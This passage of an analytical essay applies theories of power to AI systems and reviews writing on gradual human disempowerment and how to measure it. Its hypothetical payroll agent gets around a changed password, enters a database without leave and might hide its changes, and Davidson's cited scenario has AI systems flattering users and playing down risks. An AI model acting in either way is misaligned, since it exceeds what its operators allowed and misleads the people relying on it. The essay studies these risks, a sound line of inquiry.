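Lukes bases the claim that today's models are not agents on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which compares the models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price has no intentions, but it summarizes what huge numbers of buyers and sellers know. A language model similarly summarizes an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise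 their picture of it with new evidence, and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could never do this, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it.

Their comparison suits the chatbot that advises on quarrels, since its replies draw on a vast number of human replies, better than it suits the payroll agent. When the payroll agent meets an obstacle, it looks for a way around and acts on what it finds, which no library catalog or market price does.

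Power may still be present even if no model is an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), in which Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the earlier argument, says that markets, bureaucracies and current AI all lack intentions, but that markets and bureaucracies still create power relations and can appear monstrous to the people they disadvantage. One reason is that any such system has to simplify. Developers who train a model to do well on average accept that it will do worse in rare situations, so small groups of people bear more of its errors, even though nobody meant to harm them. Lukes would attribute the power to whoever could have prevented this.

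### Systems that could do otherwise

Lazar also holds that only agents can have power, but he doesn't require an agent to be conscious or capable of moral judgment. On his account, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies preset rules, like the benefits formula, may be only a tool of the people who put it in place. A system that has learned its own behavior and works too fast and on too large a scale for its operators to control effectively may hold power itself. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases.

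They are less clear than he suggests, because a developer can control a chatbot's overall behavior without controlling each reply. The developer of the quarrel chatbot can't decide what it will tell a particular woman about her husband, but can retrain it to take the user's side less often, or withdraw it. A shop manager has similar control over a sales assistant. He sets the rules and can fire her, but she decides how to treat each customer, and we would normally say that both have some power over customers. The chatbot and its developer could likewise both have power over users, the chatbot through its individual answers and the developer through the general pattern of those answers.

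Lazar's condition that A "could do otherwise" also needs explaining. Chance can't be enough, since a tossed coin could also have landed the other way. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more demanding standard. An intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on both. List argues that firms and countries meet this standard, as people do. Social scientists can't explain what a firm does without attributing goals to it, and he thinks we have provisional grounds for believing in whatever our best explanations require, as with gravity. The people who happen to be walking down a street don't form an agent, because attributing goals to them as a group adds nothing to the explanation of what they do.

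The same test separates the four cases. Anyone who knows the benefits formula can calculate every payment, and supposing that the program wants to save money adds nothing. But someone who supposes that the payroll agent is trying to finish its task can predict that it will look for another way in if the password stops working. The recommender falls in between. Saying that it wants clicks predicts the same rankings as saying that it ranks videos by expected clicks. List himself says that some weaker AI systems may be best viewed as advanced tools.

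His comparison also creates a problem for Lukes, who accepts that organizations can hold power and so needs a reason to exclude an AI system that meets the same conditions. He could point out that a firm consists of people who can listen to a complaint or go to prison, and that it owns assets a court can seize. These facts are a good reason to treat firms and AI systems differently when assigning blame, but they don't show that the payroll agent had no power over the employees whose pay it affected.

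Researchers could check Lazar's conditions by running the payroll agent many times in an isolated copy of the company's network. In some runs, they would block the route it originally took to see whether it finds another. In others, they would add a clear instruction to leave the database alone. If the agent obeys in nearly all of those runs, it could have done otherwise, but the result also suggests that its operators can control it with one sentence. The same result would therefore support one of Lazar's conditions and count against another. The clearest case of an agent holding power would be one that adapts readily to obstacles but doesn't reliably follow its operators' instructions.

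### Power without an agent

*Nobody to shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008) is a dialogue between Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward about whether power requires an agent who is responsible for it. The title comes from a scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who is about to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver answers that someone else would replace him, that he takes orders from the bank, which takes orders from the East, and that maybe there is nobody to shoot.

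Lukes and Hayward's main example is housing in American cities. Lukes sees power when a landlord turns away black tenants, or when an official who could help them fails to. When thousands of white families each move to the suburbs for their own reasons, and the city loses the taxes it needs, he sees structure, not power. Hayward objects that people also made this structure and could change it. She argues that a theory of power that leaves it out overlooks much of what limits people's freedom.

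She shows how a deliberate policy can become a structure. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages for white families buying homes in racially exclusive areas. Until the early 1960s, less than 2 percent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. The agency later stopped discriminating, but by then many white families had their savings in homes whose value seemed to depend on the race of their neighbors. They could keep the pattern going just by looking after their property.

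A recommender could have similarly lasting effects. If the video site corrected its software, the people who had built careers on dieting videos would still have reasons to make and promote them, but an investigator who examined only the corrected recommender would find nothing wrong.

Lukes replies that people can study and fight a structure without calling it power. He also grants that anyone who could help to remedy an injustice is responsible for doing so, and to that extent powerful, even if they did nothing to cause it. This brings him close to Hayward, who is concerned with constraints that people could remedy. They still differ about cases where a remedy would take so many people that no group able to act exists yet. For such cases, Hayward (2006) proposes in *On power and responsibility* that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help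 reshape them. By that standard, the video site has a problem if teenagers and their parents can't influence how it ranks videos, even if no one is at fault.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Hayward by treating agency as distributed across people and objects. One of his examples is the speed bump, which slows drivers much as a police officer would. His approach draws attention to objects that other theories leave out, but it doesn't by itself distinguish the payroll agent from a speed bump, since both change what people do.

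In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They describe this as a claim about how the systems function, which doesn't imply that the systems are conscious or are persons. They cite the corporation as a precedent, saying the law came to treat it as an actor because others were already negotiating with it and regulating it. They count something as an actor when others must organize their behavior around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and can't easily bypass it. They exclude markets because a market has no clear boundaries and makes no decisions of its own.

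This criterion gives odd results. The benefits formula meets it, since claimants plan their working hours around the formula, treat its result as a decision and can't avoid it. The payroll agent may not meet it, because nobody knew what the agent was doing, so nobody adjusted to it. The criterion seems to measure how much people depend on a system, and people also depend on many things that aren't AI.

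Some of the examples in *The Digital Gorilla* also count against describing such systems as centers of power. After the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. Amazon scrapped a hiring tool that downgraded résumés containing the word "women's". In both cases, people introduced the system and later removed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that all of AI's legitimacy comes from the people and institutions that rely on it.

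### Where the verdicts differ

The table gives each account's most likely verdict on who or what holds the power:

| | Lukes | Lazar | Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits formula | The people who set it | The people who set it | The formula |
| Recommender | The company, if it could have found out | The company, if it can effectively control what the recommender promotes | The recommender |
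| Quarrel chatbot | The developer | The chatbot | The chatbot |
| Payroll agent | Whoever could have stopped it | The agent | Unclear, since nobody had adjusted to it |

Lukes and Lazar largely agree about the first two cases. They attribute power to different holders in the chatbot case, but both could be right if the chatbot and its developer have power over different things. They disagree more deeply about the payroll agent. If a careless engineer left the password in the file, Lukes can attribute power to her. But if everyone had taken all the precautions they could and the agent still got in, Lukes would have to treat the damage like that of a flood and say that nobody held power. So on his view, the more completely a system escapes human control, the less power there is. This is consistent, but it means his theory explains little about the systems that people may have most reason to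 fear.

The disagreement partly reflects different purposes. Morriss, whose work Hayward and Lukes discuss, argued that we need a concept of power because we want to know what we and others can do, whom to hold responsible, and how free a society leaves its members. An engineer protecting the database wants to know what the agent can do, and attributing goals to it will help her predict its next move. An employee who didn't get his wages wants to find a person or firm that can compensate him. A voter judging the whole system wants to know about every constraint that people could remove, including unintended ones. *Agency and structure* (2008) similarly concludes that structural and agent-based accounts can both be true, and that the choice between them reveals how the speaker wants to change the world.

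Whichever account is right, the company should change the password, restrict the agent's permissions and keep better logs. The choice between accounts matters more for the law. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers build them to function as moral agents, or if someone has accepted liability for what they do. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check quality. He also argues that liability agreements work only by applying ordinary rules about when groups are responsible, so AI doesn't require new ones. This seems right, since a hospital that accepts liability for a surgical robot is doing much the same as it already does for its surgeons. But List's proposal would still be useful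 in practice, because it would settle who pays before anyone gets hurt.

### Excuses and blind spots

Saying that an AI system holds power could help its makers and users avoid blame. If a benefits office can say that the AI refused a claim, its managers may seem to have had no part in the decision. One reason Lukes gives for tying power to people is that powerful people like to escape responsibility by "blaming the system".

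An AI system's power over claimants doesn't excuse the office that uses it, just as a sales assistant's power over customers doesn't excuse the manager who trained her badly. People may accept the excuse anyway. To test this, researchers could give two randomly assigned groups the same report of wrongly refused claims, except that one version says "the AI refused" and the other says "the office's software refused". They would then ask both groups who should compensate the claimants. If the first group demands less from the office, the wording protects it.

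*The Digital Gorilla* itself shows how this can happen. It reports that a fraud detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims, and that the chain of accountability "collapses into code". But it also reports that claimants had no meaningful way to contest a decision, and that the department paused parts of the system when the public criticized it. Both facts suggest that people in the department could have acted sooner.

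Naming only people creates a different risk, that investigators will stop looking when they can't find a culprit. Suppose five rival companies run chatbots that each take the user's side slightly too often. Each company measures its own effect on couples and finds it too small to worry about, yet together the five cause thousands of separations a year. An investigator would probably never find out which company was to blame for a particular separation.

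Hayward's answer draws on the political theorist Iris Young, who thought that everyone who contributes to such an outcome shares a political responsibility to change it, even if nobody is at fault. The five companies could then have a duty to pool their data and agree on a remedy without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. But when millions of people share a responsibility, each can leave it to the others, whereas Lukes's approach at least identifies particular parties as responsible.

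### Who could have changed the outcome

A practical test that accounts for both risks is to ask who could have changed the outcome, and what they would have lost by doing so. Lukes already ties power to the ability to act otherwise. The potential loss matters because almost anyone could have done something. Steinbeck's driver could have refused to move his tractor, but he would have lost his job and somebody else would have flattened the house.

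Suppose 30 percent of the videos that the site recommends to teenagers are about dieting. Investigators might find these possibilities:

| Who | What they could have done | Dieting videos as a result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teenager | Clear her viewing history every week | 15% for her, 30% for others | Losing recommendations she likes |
| One engineer | Change the ranking without permission | 30%, because a colleague would reverse it | Her job |
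| Head of product | Stop training on clicks from under-18s | 12% | 1% of advertising revenue |
| Government | Require this of every video site | 12% on all sites | Two years of legislative work |

The head of product had the most power over this site's recommendations, because she could have changed them a great deal with little effort or loss. She had this power even though the recommender learned its behavior by itself. Whether she is also to blame depends on whether she knew about the dieting videos or could easily have found out.

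She might reply that teenagers would have gone to a rival site for the same videos. If that is true, she could have changed what they saw on her site but not how many of these videos they saw altogether. Investigators therefore have to say which outcome they mean and consider groups as well as individuals. If two sites each show enough dieting videos to cause the harm, neither could have prevented it alone, and investigators who tested one site at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any power.

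The test also doesn't settle who acted wrongly. The driver couldn't have saved the house, but he was still the one who knocked it down.

People who failed to act have an incentive to exaggerate the consequences they would have faced for acting. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, pointed out that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. One way to check a claim of helplessness is to find someone in a similar position who acted, and see what consequences they faced. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending supplies and a rescue team. The comparison is imperfect because sending combat troops into an American city carries greater legal and political risks than sending a sheriff's rescue team. Lukes accepts that deciding where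 such limits on action lie is a contentious judgment.

The difficulty of stopping an agent can also change quickly. In the payroll case, an engineer could have deleted the old password in ten minutes. Once the agent was inside the database, stopping it might have meant shutting down the payroll system and paying everyone late. If it had also hidden its changes, perhaps nobody could have stopped it in time. From then on, it would make sense to say that the agent itself held power, provided that tests on copies showed it could have acted otherwise. The engineer would still be responsible, because she could easily have prevented all of it beforehand. A company can find out how much control it has before anything goes wrong by having staff try to stop a test copy of the agent at different stages and recording how long they take and what else stops working.

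## How power could shift without a seizure

A company that can stop any of its AI agents may still depend on them so heavily that it never does. If most companies, ministries and media firms reach that point, people could lose much of their influence over society without any system breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves gradually and no AI system plans a takeover.

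### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions have needed people. Factories need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers need writers. By Emerson's rule, this need gives people power, because they can withhold what they provide. *Position*, a version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, makes the stronger claim that societal systems have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation.

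How well people are treated doesn't depend only on whether they are needed. Plantation owners needed slaves and treated them terribly, while many countries treat retired people fairly well although no employer needs them. Being needed helps people most when they can also refuse to cooperate, and people nobody needs may still have votes or relatives who care about them.

Next, machines become cheaper than people at most kinds of work. People then lose wages and their part in running firms, and AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Until now, a society that adopted ideas ruinous to its members also ruined its own workforce, which limited how far such ideas could spread. That limit would disappear once machines did the work. A state that can tax AI companies and enforce its laws with machines also has less reason to care whether citizens cooperate.

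Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People who no longer earn wages might ask the state to tax AI companies, but the companies may already have more influence over the state than voters do. Organizations that keep people in charge on principle may lose to cheaper rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to steer society, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

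The closest thing to a test of this argument is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or gas revenue and needs few taxes from its citizens. Such states often give their citizens little say, as the argument implies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. It still needed its citizens' work, though, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither work nor taxes from its citizens. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought the paper needed more concrete scenarios and evidence, but singled out rentier states as an exception.

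### From advice to dependence

A smaller example shows how the forms of power might combine. Suppose a city's transport department asks an AI system which of three bus plans is best, and usually takes its advice. A year later, the staff let it draft the three plans as well. They get used to its format, which gives each plan a single score for cost per passenger, and a residents' proposal without a score starts to look amateurish. Eventually none of the staff remember how to draft a plan without the system, and the department's contracts and timetables all depend on it.

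| Step | Form of power | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow the advice | Decision power | Bad advice misled physicians in Pakistan, but a risk score hardly changed a Wisconsin judge's decisions | That officials follow advice more and more over the years |
| The system drafts the options | Agenda power | A UK tool's first lists contained 90% of the main themes officials finally approved | That following advice leads officials to hand over the drafting |
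| Staff expect its framing | Preference-shaping power and norms | Applicants present themselves as more analytical to an AI | That officials come to dismiss proposals in another form |
| Leaving becomes costly | Structural power | Studies of whether doctors lose skills disagree | That a department could not recover within a few years |

The evidence for the individual steps is better than the evidence that one leads to the next. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that AI systems effectively make decisions by structuring people's choices, even when people formally keep the final say. They cite the Dutch experiments on automation bias, among other work, but those experiments found no such bias and didn't test what happens when an algorithm drafts the options.

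A chain of steps is also less likely than any one of them. If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would have a 24 percent chance. But the steps could come in another order. A city that dismisses its planners to save money becomes dependent on the AI system first, and then follows its advice because nobody is left to check it.

Measuring one form of power can also miss another. When the system drafts all three plans, the staff can reject its favorite every time and still adopt one of its plans. Dahl's M for its recommendation would be close to zero, even though the system had chosen all their options. Researchers could test the second and third steps by randomly assigning some departments to draft their own options for two years while the others leave the drafting to the system. They would then send every department the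 same unusual proposal from residents and see which ones took it seriously.

### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks such accounts leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters recently went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers better, while China's government controls deployment more tightly than either. He therefore thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

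He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it led people to prevent that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about organized resistance, beyond suggesting that automated security forces could contain a revolt. But Jedlička's examples also show the limits of resistance. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and a studio that could get good scripts from AI would lose little in a strike. Resistance therefore depends partly on people still being needed, so it has the best chance of working early.

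Some of Jedlička's other mechanisms could speed up the decline. He expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to defend it, and he notes that early choices can be hard to reverse, as when a British law set the country's railway gauge in 1846. He doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed, and he grants that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable, but it doesn't show that it is improbable.

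### Whether leaders would notice and cooperate

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises a different doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if AI systems were aligned, meaning they did what people wanted. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson also thinks a slow decline would give everyone time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it.

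Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* lists leaving the problem to future AI among the common ways researchers set the argument aside. Identifying this habit doesn't refute Davidson. A better reply is that people who notice a problem may still lose out if they act on it alone.

Suppose two delivery companies employ people to review their AI systems' decisions. If both keep their reviewers, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops them, it earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both drop them, each earns $8 million, because price cuts use up the savings and mistakes become more common. Each company earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if they had both kept them.

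Davidson points out that leaders face such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company keeps its reviewers until it believes the other has dropped theirs, then drops its own permanently. The first company to drop them gains $2 million in the first year and loses $2 million in every later year. Cooperation therefore pays if the company values next year's profit at least 50 percent as much as this year's. That threshold rises to about 71 percent if the other company takes two years to find out, and to about 93 percent if it takes ten. Agreements to keep people in charge depend on quick detection or an enforced law.

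Competition among AI developers might also protect people, since customers can leave a developer whose system serves them badly, but they may prefer a system that does so in the long run. In trying to make the best case for the argument, Davidson describes a future in which about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of others that adapt their models, compete to sell systems that flatter people and play down distant risks. Truthful systems are available, but most people don't want them, and those who do tend to use AI less and so fall behind. This scenario is consistent with Claude users' above-average approval of potentially disempowering conversations. Davidson thinks this kind of future is possible but isn't convinced that it is plausible.

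### Whether the owners would gain the power instead

Davidson thinks it more likely that a few people would gain the power that others lose. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and those owners are human by default. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

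*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who has a similar worry. In that expert's example, people delegate more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, which gives the companies' owners more influence.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, disputes that owners would stay in control. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings likewise began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

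These examples show that people can lose power while keeping their property or title, but the power that the kings and aristocrats lost went to other people. The kings also fought to keep it, and Charles I was beheaded in 1649 after going to war with Parliament. For everyone to lose power, owners would have to let AI systems direct their wealth and become unable to take back control. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own anything, since an owner can compete just as well by letting a system invest her money unsupervised. But if she never checks what it does, she may find it hard to resume control.

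The two outcomes could feel much the same to most people, who would lose their say in both. The remedies differ, because breaking up a company or taxing its owners can spread power that a few people hold but does little if the owners have also lost control.

### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific way the state could decline. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make this worse. Officials would then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies and hand over more decisions to AI because it is faster. Eventually they would lack the expertise to challenge its recommendations, and the systems would go on pursuing values that people have since revised.

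The paper's model tracks C, an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

D is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI without deliberating, and δ is the rate at which this delegation erodes capacity. The loss from disuse, α, applies only in years when nobody uses the capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If officials delegate every decision and nobody uses the capacity, it falls by 17 percent a year, so about 6 percent is left after 15 years.

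Sahoo reports that the point of no return arrives after 15 to 20 years with these values, 40 to 50 years with slower rates, and 8 to 12 with faster ones. Every version ends the same way, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust. But nothing in the equation can raise capacity, so any constant level of delegation eventually brings it close to zero, and the rates only change how long that takes. Sahoo also says that a package of reforms lets capacity recover, but this equation can't produce a recovery.

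Training could prevent a collapse. If it restored 5 percent of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 23 percent even with complete delegation and no use. That may or may not be enough to challenge an AI system.

The evidence for the rates is weak too. Sahoo says that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice, but the paper cited for this is about short-term memory, and its title, which begins "No temporal decay", suggests that it found no fading over time.

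Sahoo also finds that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and didn't recover when the economy did. According to Sahoo, prevention's share of total federal spending fell from 86 to 52 percent, but the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was only a few percent. The percentages might describe prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are right, they suggest only that crises can crowd out prevention. They aren't evidence about AI, because officials weren't delegating these budgets to AI for most of the period. The first step of the mechanism is believable, but the mechanism is still a hypothesis, and Sahoo acknowledges that it needs testing in more countries and with more kinds of data.

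### What a society could measure

Sharma and colleagues noted in January 2026 that few empirical studies had examined how AI use affects human empowerment, and their own data describe individual conversations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even in the military, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, and suggests tracking it over time to detect it before its worst effects.

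*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes scoring human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low score and no realistic way for people to regain influence. This is sensible, because people can delegate a great deal without counting as permanently disempowered, as long as they can change their minds. But several separate indicators would be more useful than a single score, which doesn't show who has the influence. A country where one official can overrule every AI system might score well even though nobody else has any say.

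Governments could record what share of decisions a person proposed, and how often people reversed what an AI system had decided. The nearest existing figures come from single organizations, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude "leads". Such records could overstate how much control people have if an official formally proposes plans that a chatbot suggested to her, or if people reverse many trivial decisions but no important ones. Reviewers would have to trace a sample of major decisions back to the first draft.

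**Time for review.** Sahoo suggests comparing how long people take to make a decision with how long an AI system takes to recommend one. But even a long deadline can leave little time for each case. An official with ten working days to review 400 files has about 12 minutes for each, and she may spend them reading a summary written by the system she is supposed to check. Planting errors would test whether reviewers have enough time to catch mistakes.

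**How policy responds to opinion.** Political scientists already measure how closely policy follows public opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policies with what the government did between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens had little or no independent influence once the preferences of the rich and of interest groups were taken into account. Average citizens still often got what they wanted because they often agreed with the rich, which in Barry's terms made them lucky. The same could happen with AI. Frequent agreement between policy and opinion could also mean that AI systems had changed opinion to match policy. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether opinion or policy changed first, but it would miss any influence from before the first survey.

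The British government dropped its exam-grading algorithm in 2020, but isolated cases like this don't show how often attempts to withdraw a system succeed. Even a complete list of attempts could be misleading. Suppose 100 agencies use AI systems, and only the ten that could most easily manage without them try to withdraw them. If all ten succeed, the success rate is 100 percent, although the other 90 may be unable to stop using theirs. A switch from one AI system to another would also count as a success, although the agency would still depend on AI.

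A government could avoid the first problem by choosing agencies at random each year and having them work without AI for a month, with little warning and a way to stop if anyone is at risk. It would publish how many agencies kept up their work, how much slower they were and how many mistakes they made. It should start while some agencies still do the same work without AI, because there may be no one to compare against later.
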